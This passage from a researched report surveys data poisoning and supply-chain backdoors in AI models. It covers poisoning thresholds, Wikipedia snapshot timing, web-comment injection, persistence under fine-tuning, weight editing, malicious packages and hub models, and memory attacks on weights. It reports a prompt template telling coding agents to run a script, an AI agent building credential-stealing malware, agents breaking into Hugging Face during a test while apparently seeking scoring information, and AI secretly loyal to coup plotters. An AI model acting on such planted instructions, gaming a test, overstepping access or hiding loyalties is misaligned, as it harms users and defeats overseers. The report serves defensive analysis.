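In this formula, n is the total number of examples and p is the number of poisoned ones. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the outer exponent and moves the success rate closer to 1. By this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the p required for an 80% success rate by only about 17%. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, had a much larger effect than n. Reducing it 16-fold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

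A few dozen poisoned examples are not always enough. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on fine-tuning, doubling the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20 raised the success rate in seven of eight configurations. The largest increase was from 4.8% to 28.6%, so that attack still failed most of the time.

### Whether the backdoor lasts

When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data, the backdoor's switch to German slowly faded. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. At first, the model also sometimes changed language after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. These mistakes disappeared much faster than the backdoor during clean training, which helps the attacker because testers have fewer accidental signs of the backdoor to notice.

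In the Llama experiments, the order of the data mattered. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

The researchers then imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. The test favoured the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted.

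The main experiment, which used 72 models, stopped at the end of pretraining, so it doesn't show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would remain in a finished chatbot. The planted behaviour was also harmless gibberish, and no model had more than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that the result makes pretraining attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. Anthropic similarly notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety rules.

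Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through a complete training process. The poison was meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then trained the models on clean data, with methods including fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, to act as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

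| Model size | Success with file path | Success with rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt. This measure is generous, although a deployed agent might well encounter a trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. Success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. With another style of poison, the success rate on the file path at 4 billion parameters was 3.2%.

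All of these figures come from a poison rate of 0.1%, which in this experiment meant about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish attack. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command less often, on 0.8% of prompts, so neither number is precise. The experiment does show that a harmful backdoor from pretraining can survive a full course of clean training, which had been an open question. It is not evidence that 250 documents would be enough to plant one.

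### Getting poison onto the pages that developers collect

According to Anthropic, the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting documents into the training set, rather than writing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to guarantee that poisoned examples enter a training set. The first targets large image datasets, many of which are lists of web addresses and captions. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. If a website's domain name has lapsed by then, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the listed address.

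The researchers looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets and checked what they would cost. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of a dataset, depending on which of the ten it was, and the share was generally larger for older datasets. The attacker could not change the captions, but could choose domains whose captions suited the attack.

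Those prices are for the datasets as they were in 2022 and 2023. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets now include a digital fingerprint of each original file, as the researchers recommended, so that developers can detect a swapped picture. The researchers also added support for these checks to the most popular download tool.

Their second method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But developers often use periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could work out, to the minute, when it would copy a given article and insert a false edit just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the false version even after volunteers corrected the live page.

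Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate from this research that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Souly and colleagues put this at 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, but all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset, a small part of either amount would be enough. As defences, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or waiting for moderators' corrections before finalising a snapshot. In their disclosure statement, they say that they notified Wikipedia but do not mention any change to the snapshots.

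### Comments on other people's websites

Public comment sections offer a less certain route, but one that covers far more of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the saved pages with short poisoned ones. The poison survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time. After that, about 5.5% of the affected pages passed filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance for an average page:

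0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages would have no comments, so the attacker would post on only about 6,300.

The 250-document figure may not apply here, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with one short poisoned comment each would have the same effect. The researchers also planted the comments in saved pages to avoid spamming real websites, so they did not measure how many comments spam protection would have blocked. They tested only one developer's filters.

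Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of false claims intact. Online advertisements proved ineffective for attackers, because the text of an advert normally loads separately from the page and does not appear in the version that Common Crawl saves.

### Labellers, users and sensors

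Contractors have a more direct route into a training set because developers pay them to supply data. Souly and colleagues warn that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning examples, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of web attacks. Zhang and colleagues consider this route less practical because developers often check and curate such data by hand. These checks are important because a single contractor could write 50 to 90 examples, the counts from the fine-tuning experiments, in a few days.

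Having several workers label each example helps less than one might expect. Suppose 5% of workers are colluding, and each example gets the label chosen by most of three randomly selected workers. The colluders would hold a majority on about 0.7% of examples, or about 725 in a dataset of 100,000. They could exploit only the examples that contained their trigger. Workers who write their own examples can add the trigger themselves, but those who only label have to wait for examples that already contain it.

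Users can poison a model through feedback if the developer trains on their ratings. A user can include a trigger in the prompt but normally rates answers that the model wrote, so the user has to get the model to produce a harmful answer before rewarding it.

Clean ratings may also undo earlier poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning about 22 (0.5%) of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. DPO on clean preference data then deactivated it. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, however, DPO barely reduced the success rate of the file-path trigger, from 92.0% to 91.3%. Their attack used far more poison and began in pretraining, either of which might explain the difference. An attacker who could also corrupt the ratings might prevent DPO from deactivating the backdoor.

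Sensors in the field record whatever an adversary puts in front of them. Suppose an army retrains its soldier classifier on footage from its own drones, and the enemy wants the classifier to mistake soldiers wearing a particular patch for civilians. The enemy would have to put the patch on civilians, because if its soldiers wore it, analysts would correctly label them as soldiers and the classifier would learn to associate the patch with soldiers. Putting the patch on civilians would be a clean-label attack, which Turner and colleagues found mostly fails when the images are already easy to classify.

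The danger is greater when nobody labels the recordings. In NIST's example of an industrial attack detector, the operator treats everything recorded during normal operation as normal, so an attacker who interferes during that time can get the resulting readings labeled normal. The document counts from language models don't indicate how many poisoned sensor readings this attack would require.

### What the Pravda network shows

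The Pravda network is the main case in which a state-linked operation seems to have used the open web in this way. Hershkovitz dates its activity from 2014 to 2025 and lists language editions of Wikipedia among the places where it put content. He writes that the material "may" later enter training data or reach users through retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while answering. This is evidence of attempted influence, but it does not establish an effect through training or retrieval.

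A chatbot could repeat the network's claims because it was trained on the network's pages or because it found them in a web search. If it searched the web and cited one of the pages, the effect came through retrieval, and blocking the site would stop it. To show an effect through training, researchers would have to turn search off and compare the model with one trained on the same data without the network's pages. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial models, so retrieval is much easier to demonstrate.

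Controlled experiments suggest that slanted content can influence a model through training, but their results differ on how much of the influence lasts. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. A hundredth of the poison left a similar gap of 2.3 points, so the remaining effect may be mostly noise. Smaller models kept more of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that planted beliefs survived both fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

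Before fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still moved by 11.2 points when only 0.001% of its training tokens were poisoned. So small an amount may have had an effect because little other text compares these pairs of companies directly. A propaganda network would probably have more influence on obscure subjects than on a war that thousands of news organisations cover every day.

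## Backdoors that arrive with pretrained models and software libraries

An attacker who supplies the finished model doesn't have to get poisoned text past a scraper and a quality filter. The customer downloads the model as a folder of files and installs software libraries to run it. These files can contain malicious code, malicious weights or both. Malicious code runs on the customer's computer with the user's permissions, so it can steal passwords, copy files or alter other models stored there. Malicious weights only change the model's output, which does harm when a person or a program, such as an AI agent that can run commands, acts on it.

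Microsoft has built a scanner for backdoored language models, but the company treats tampered code as ordinary malware and leaves it to malware scanners. Those scanners miss poisoned weights, and a scanner built for weights won't detect a password stealer in the loading script. Attackers can also tamper with a model's architecture and with the prompt template that often comes with it, which is the text that the software wraps around each user's message.

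| Part of the download | What tampering can do | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries and loading scripts | Run any program on the host | Malware scanners, code review |
| Weights | Change outputs when a trigger appears | Backdoor scanners, tests of behaviour |
| Architecture | Change outputs, even after retraining | Review of the network's definition |
| Prompt template | Slip instructions into every conversation | Reading the template |

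### What a fine-tuned model inherits

*Inherited Weights* (2026) calls models with a common pretrained ancestor a family, and lists backdoors, knowledge and memorised data among the things a descendant can inherit. Renaming the descendant changes none of these. A family can include models from different companies and countries. For example, the US company Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5, which a Chinese company developed.

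Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on how the new training interacts with it. One step of fine-tuning moves the weights θ a small distance against the gradient of the clean loss, g_clean. The loss on triggered examples then changes roughly as follows:

L_backdoor(after) ≈ L_backdoor(before) − η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Here η is the learning rate, and the product in brackets measures how closely the two gradients align. If it is zero, fine-tuning does not change the backdoor, as in the toy soldier classifier. If it is negative, the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is positive, the customer's own training strengthens the backdoor.

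*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tested backdoors in coding agents. The researchers strengthened some of the backdoors before release by increasing this product, knowing what kind of work the customer would train the model for but not the customer's data. The trigger was a comment in a piece of code, and the planted behaviour was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The backdoors worked every time before the simulated customer began training. The customer then fine-tuned the model on clean examples of successful work and applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the attack success rate after each stage for the plain and strengthened backdoors.

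| Model size | Plain, after fine-tuning | Plain, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect. Even the low rates matter for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly. At 7% per encounter, the chance of at least one theft in ten encounters is about 52%, assuming the encounters are independent.

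The 30-billion-parameter results, however, don't show that an attacker can hide this backdoor in a good agent of that size. The clean model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard software benchmark, but the backdoored versions solved only 5% to 7% before the customer trained them. A buyer who ran that benchmark would have rejected them.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) compared ways of planting a backdoor in small language models. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the trigger made them refuse to answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, which is about the best a customer could do without knowing the trigger. Each cell shows the attack success rate before and after this fine-tuning.

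| How the backdoor was made | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned examples | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| Directly edited weights | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| Trigger chosen to survive fine-tuning | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

After a second round of fine-tuning, on programming and mathematics, the specially chosen triggers still worked 99% to 100% of the time. The researchers had mixed some data from the original task into that round, as developers often do to stop a model from forgetting what it knows, and this also helped preserve the backdoor. When they left that data out for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell too.

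Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) trained a model to reveal its confidential system prompt, using input length as the trigger. Fine-tuning the model to sort news articles, an unrelated task, cut the attack's success rate to about 40%. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so a customer who tested only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

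*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Its attack altered only the parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes, and the robot still strayed from its normal path after fine-tuning on clean data. When the researchers put the backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning averaged only 10.8%.

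Fine-tuning is thus a decent defence against careless attackers, but it works poorly when the attacker has planned for it. Most of the measurements come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they are not reliable estimates of how often backdoors survive fine-tuning in the larger models.

### Backdoors made without poisoned data

An attacker who has the weights can skip training and edit them directly. The method called BadEdit, which supplied the edited weights in the comparison by Cui and colleagues, treats a backdoor as a false fact to insert into the model's memory. Some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table. They multiply an internal signal k by a matrix of weights W to get a result. In a simplified version, the attacker wants the trigger's signal k* to give a chosen result v*, and adds this to the matrix:

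ΔW = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying ΔW by k* gives exactly the missing amount, v* − Wk*. Multiplying it by a signal at right angles to k* gives zero, so unrelated inputs keep their old results. Real signals overlap, so edits also affect ordinary inputs. BadEdit needed only 15 prompts, but accuracy in the smallest model fell to 70%, compared with about 92% for a clean model after fine-tuning. The two larger models lost less accuracy.

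A customer may also add the backdoor to a clean model without realising it. Many developers fine-tune with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small file of extra weights that the software adds to the original ones. Instead of changing a whole matrix W, training produces two thin matrices whose product adjusts it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running such systems, describes a poisoned adapter for a pharmaceutical laboratory's AI assistant. The file was 35 MB and took one graphics processor and 270 training examples to make. The well-known base model would pass every check because it is clean, so the laboratory would have to test the model and adapter together.

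Architectural backdoors need no change to the weights at all. In the worked example, the attacker had to train the classifier until the weight u on the patch reached 9. Suppose that the program defining the network instead contained a fixed rule:

score = w·x + 9t

If the customer threw away all the weights and retrained from scratch on perfect data, training would find a new w but leave the 9 unchanged, because the 9 isn't a weight. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) with a backdoor that used common building blocks of image networks to detect a checkerboard pattern and survived complete retraining.

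The extra path has to appear somewhere in the network's definition, so in principle a reviewer can see it. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford et al., 2024) reports that developers shown definitions with suspicious components identified them as backdoors in only 37% of cases. An operator can avoid most of the problem by writing the definition itself or using a standard one, which takes far fewer resources than training a model.

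### Why opening a model file can run a program

For years, most models built with PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for training neural networks, came in a format called pickle. Python's designers made pickle to save almost any object in a program, not only tables of numbers. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include calling a named function with given arguments. That function can run system commands, so an attacker can hide code in the file that runs when the user loads the model, even if the weights in the file are good.

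Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default blocks model files from calling any function outside a short list needed to rebuild the weights. This reduces the risk, but the loader still has to interpret instructions from an untrusted file. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that in versions before 2.6, an attacker could run code even when the user had turned this restriction on.

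Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format, which stores a model's weights without instructions for the computer to run. Each file starts with the name, dimensions and starting position of every table of weights. The numbers follow, and the loader copies them into memory. Opening the file therefore can't start a program unless the loader has a bug.

Safetensors leaves two gaps. A file in this format can still contain backdoored weights, and it doesn't include the network's definition. The user's software already has definitions for common architectures, but the folder for a model with an unusual one may include its own Python files, which the loader can run if the trust_remote_code setting is enabled.

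ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack on 24 November 2026 that the security company JFrog discovered. A Hugging Face account offered a supposedly improved Llama model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. Anyone who loaded the model with custom code enabled would run a credential stealer before the software read any weights. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, where the stealer sent the agent's own keys and database password to the public site. Five hours later the same account uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

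### How a compromised package reaches a training cluster

A training cluster is a group of machines that work on one model. Before a job starts, engineers assemble its software, which may include dozens of packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection most Python users rely on. The cluster then copies this software to every machine. Each package runs with the job's permissions, so anyone who controls one package can normally read the training data, write the saved weights and use the company's cloud keys.

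In an early case, people who installed the Linux nightly build of PyTorch, its daily test version, between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received a malicious package. The build needed a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a package with the same name to the public repository PyPI, and the installation tool installed that one instead. The malicious package collected system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

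In December 2024 attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to two releases of Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images. They exploited the automated build scripts on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Because they added the miner during the build, reviewing the public source code would not have revealed it. A second pair of malicious releases followed a few days later.

The most serious cases so far involve LiteLLM, a library that lets one program use models from many companies. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that many companies run automatically on their own software. The group apparently used credentials from that attack to gain access to LiteLLM, and on 24 March it published two malicious versions (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026; ITPro,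 *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*). One of them installed a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

Installing this version on one machine could also endanger a whole cluster. Many clusters use Kubernetes to distribute work among machines, and ITPro reports that the malware tried to start a highly privileged program on every machine that Kubernetes managed. A researcher who installed LiteLLM to compare chatbots could therefore have exposed machines that were training other models.

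LiteLLM's developers suffered a second attack in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces it to a master key that the company accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself. The attacker used it to take over the project's code repositories and, on 21 October, released another version with a credential stealer. It stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026). The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, presumably many of them by automated systems. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

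On 17 November, two releases of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents carried a credential stealer that ran when Python started. The toolkit kept working, so users had no reason to suspect anything. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reports that the attacker published both releases within about half an hour. The second appeared after PyPI had blocked the first, which means the attacker still had permission to publish. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that the malware also requested new access tokens from cloud services, so replacing stored passwords would not necessarily have shut the attacker out.

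None of these accounts describes an attacker changing a model's weights or training data. The attackers wanted money and logins. But the stolen logins could give another attacker access to the storage where companies keep datasets and weights, and criminals sell such access. LiteLLM's March victims included large companies. The security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. In October, customers who took the software from LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

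### Malicious models on public hubs

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and popularity there is easy to fake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* describes an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that the security company HiddenLayer identified on 7 May 2026. The imitation had 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the number. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that installed password-stealing malware. A safer file format would not have prevented this, because users ran the script themselves.

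ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports a case closer to a real backdoor. In a November 2026 scan of 3.27 million public models, the security company malspark identified five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. They used GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, which holds weights, settings and the prompt template. In three of them, the template contained an instruction for any AI coding agent with command-line access to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". The other two files had a remote-control program attached to the end, and their templates made the model begin every answer with a command to unpack and start the program.

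Earlier in the year, Reese and colleagues had written that hidden triggers were not being seen outside research. The phrase "What is" is a trigger, though a crude one, and it was on a public site. However, the instruction was in readable text rather than in the weights, so anyone who opened the template could have seen it. A scanner that analysed only the weights would have passed all three models. Five in 3.27 million is a very small share, but a scan can find only what it recognises.

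An attacker could do far more by taking over the hub and replacing a model that people already trust. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test (Associated Press, *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored. The break-in is evidence that intruders can get into a hub, but not that anyone has used one to distribute altered weights.

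### A supplier with hidden loyalties

The company that trains a model can insert a backdoor without breaking into any system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the leaders of such a company, or a small group inside it, could build AI systems secretly loyal to themselves. Their example is a fully autonomous military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup.

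Much of the argument rests on AI replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup needs today, many of whom may refuse. If armed forces hand more of this work to machines, fewer people can refuse, and control over the machines' loyalty matters more. A sufficiently capable system could also behave lawfully for years and act when it judged the time was right, with no fixed trigger phrase or symbol for testers to find. If AI systems help build their successors, a disloyal one could build the same loyalty into them.

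The main doubt about a hidden loyalty is whether it is technically feasible. Backdoors in published experiments do simple things, such as issuing one command or writing one phrase. A loyalty would have to guide behaviour in situations nobody foresaw during training and survive any fine-tuning by the armed forces. Even the single command in Hu and colleagues' agent attack nearly stopped working when they changed the style of the poisoned documents. But their attacker controlled only a small part of the data, while a disloyal supplier would control all of it and could test the result repeatedly before delivery.

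There is also some evidence that auditors can find a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is encouraging if the armed forces demand the same access as the successful teams, but a ministry that buys a model as a service can only query it, as the fourth team did.

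A supplier whose contract allows it to install updates may not need to hide a backdoor in the model it first delivers. It can deliver a clean model, allow unlimited testing, and send a backdoored version later. Testing the original more thoroughly would not prevent this, so the customer would have to test each update and control when it is installed.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single group controls them all. This independence is hard to establish, because two contractors with separate staff and contracts may have fine-tuned the same base model. Both of the ministry's systems could then inherit any backdoor in that model.

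### Changing the weights while the model runs

Even if a customer has a clean model, in a safe format, from an honest supplier, an attacker may be able to change the weights after the computer copies them from the file into memory. Eclypsium, a US hardware security company, demonstrated this in October 2026. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, one model gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

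The attack uses small computers beside the main processor in a data-centre server. One is the data processing unit (DPU), which handles network traffic. To move data faster, it can read and write the server's main memory without going through the processor. An attacker who controls the DPU can find the model's weights in memory and overwrite some of them. Eclypsium says that this takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing. An attacker can also get in through the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators repair a server remotely.

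The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach one of these devices, and the owner must have left certain protections off. Both conditions are plausible. Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov had already shown in *bootkit in front of a bootkit* how to take over the start-up process of an Nvidia DPU and attack the server's memory from there. Nvidia's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in management controllers and built nine working attacks, according to its *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

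Nvidia told CNN that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Its response is largely fair. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts CNN consulted, also said the attack was fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access, but he saw no reason to doubt the results. The target is new, though. Attacks of this type usually aim to steal data or take control of a machine, while this one changed the model's answers and left the machine working normally.

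The protection Nvidia refers to limits which parts of memory each device can access, and the owner decides whether it is on. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* discusses separate attacks that also fail when this kind of protection is on, and notes that it is off by default.

Those attacks use a physical weakness of memory chips, in which rapid access to one area disturbs the bits next to it. Researchers at the University of Toronto used the same effect to damage a model's weights on an Nvidia graphics processor, according to the university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. They flipped one bit in a weight's exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. One such number can outweigh every other value in a calculation, so the technique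 is useful for wrecking a model but poorly suited to planting a precise backdoor. Eclypsium's method, by contrast, lets the attacker choose the new values.

Eclypsium's attack doesn't change the model file, so a check of that file, such as verifying the supplier's digital signature, would still pass. Restarting the model from the file should restore the clean weights, but an attacker who still controls the DPU could alter them again. An operator could also periodically compare the weights in memory with the file, but would have to run the comparison somewhere the attacker can't reach.

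An attacker may not need to change a model's weights. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent's local model server* reports that a flaw in NemoClaw, an Nvidia tool for running AI agents, allowed a malicious website to take control of the program that serves models on a developer's computer. The attacker could then attach hidden instructions to every message the agent sent to the model. The agent could write insecure code even though the weights, both in the file and in memory, would exactly match the supplier's original.

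## What poisoning could do to military and infrastructure systems

The table lists the main kinds of military and infrastructure systems that poisoning could affect. The triggers in the table are hypothetical, and several come from scenarios in Hershkovitz's study.

| System | What it learns from | Who could reach that data | Possible trigger | Result of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recognition | Labelled aerial or radar images | Labellers, suppliers, an enemy who stages what the sensor sees | A painted pattern or radar reflector | Missed enemy vehicles, fire on friendly ones |
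| Drones and ground vehicles | Sensor recordings, simulation | Suppliers of models and simulators | A marker on the route, radio interference | The vehicle slows, strays or fails its mission |
| Decision support | Web text, intelligence reports, commercial data | Web publishers, data vendors, model suppliers | The name of a ship, unit or town | A false assessment or a wrong target |
| Industrial attack detectors | Readings from normal operation | Anyone who controls a sensor or its cable | A planned sequence of false readings | Sabotage goes unnoticed |
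| Load forecasting | Past demand, weather, meter readings | Data suppliers, intruders in the utility's database | A heat wave | Too little or too much generation |
| Grid-attack detectors | Measurements from across the grid | Anyone who controls field devices | A pattern of false measurements | Operators act on a false picture |
| Network intrusion detection | Recorded traffic, malware samples, threat feeds | Anyone who can send traffic or submit samples | A marker in the traffic | An intruder gets through |

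Hershkovitz points out that some triggers, such as the sensor conditions of a mobilisation or the radio interference of a war, may never occur in peacetime, so even years of routine service might not expose the backdoor.

### Vehicles in aerial and radar images

In aerial photographs, a trigger could be a pattern painted on a vehicle. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud, builds a picture from radio echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. Paint hardly changes those echoes, so the attacker would have to attach something that does, such as a metal reflector.

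DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, developed MSTAR, a standard test set for radar classifiers, with the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) lists the contents of its usual version: 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images of ten vehicle types, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. Each type has between 232 and 299 training images, all of one individual vehicle. The test images show the same vehicle, with the radar pointed down at 15 degrees instead of 17. A high score on MSTAR is therefore fairly weak evidence of how a classifier would handle a different T-72 under a camouflage net.

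*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes poisoning experiments on eight of these vehicle types. The researchers used a tensor network, a model that uses mathematics from quantum physics. When trained on clean data, it identified 99.05% of test images correctly. They then poisoned the training set by making a single background pixel depend on the vehicle type. In another version, they covered the whole background with speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images, that also depended on the vehicle type.

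The researchers left the vehicle in the centre of each picture unchanged, so the poison was clean-label. The poisoned background gave the model a shortcut that an attacker could reproduce as a trigger. The researchers also calculated an entropy for each pixel, which indicates how much the model relies on that pixel. This helps reveal a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would get the intended answer.

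*SATBA* (2023) reports tests of an image backdoor that uses an inconspicuous trigger in ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of German traffic signs, the attack success rate exceeded 92% when the attacker poisoned more than 2% of the training images. For handwritten digits, poisoning 1% was enough for a rate of nearly 100%. Accuracy on clean images stayed within four percentage points of an unpoisoned model's.

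Two per cent of MSTAR's training set is 55 images, but 55 poisoned radar images might not work as well as SATBA's poisoned pictures. SATBA's attacker adds the trigger to the picture file and controls exactly how it looks. The echo from a reflector attached to a vehicle would change sharply with the viewing angle, as the vehicle's own echo does.

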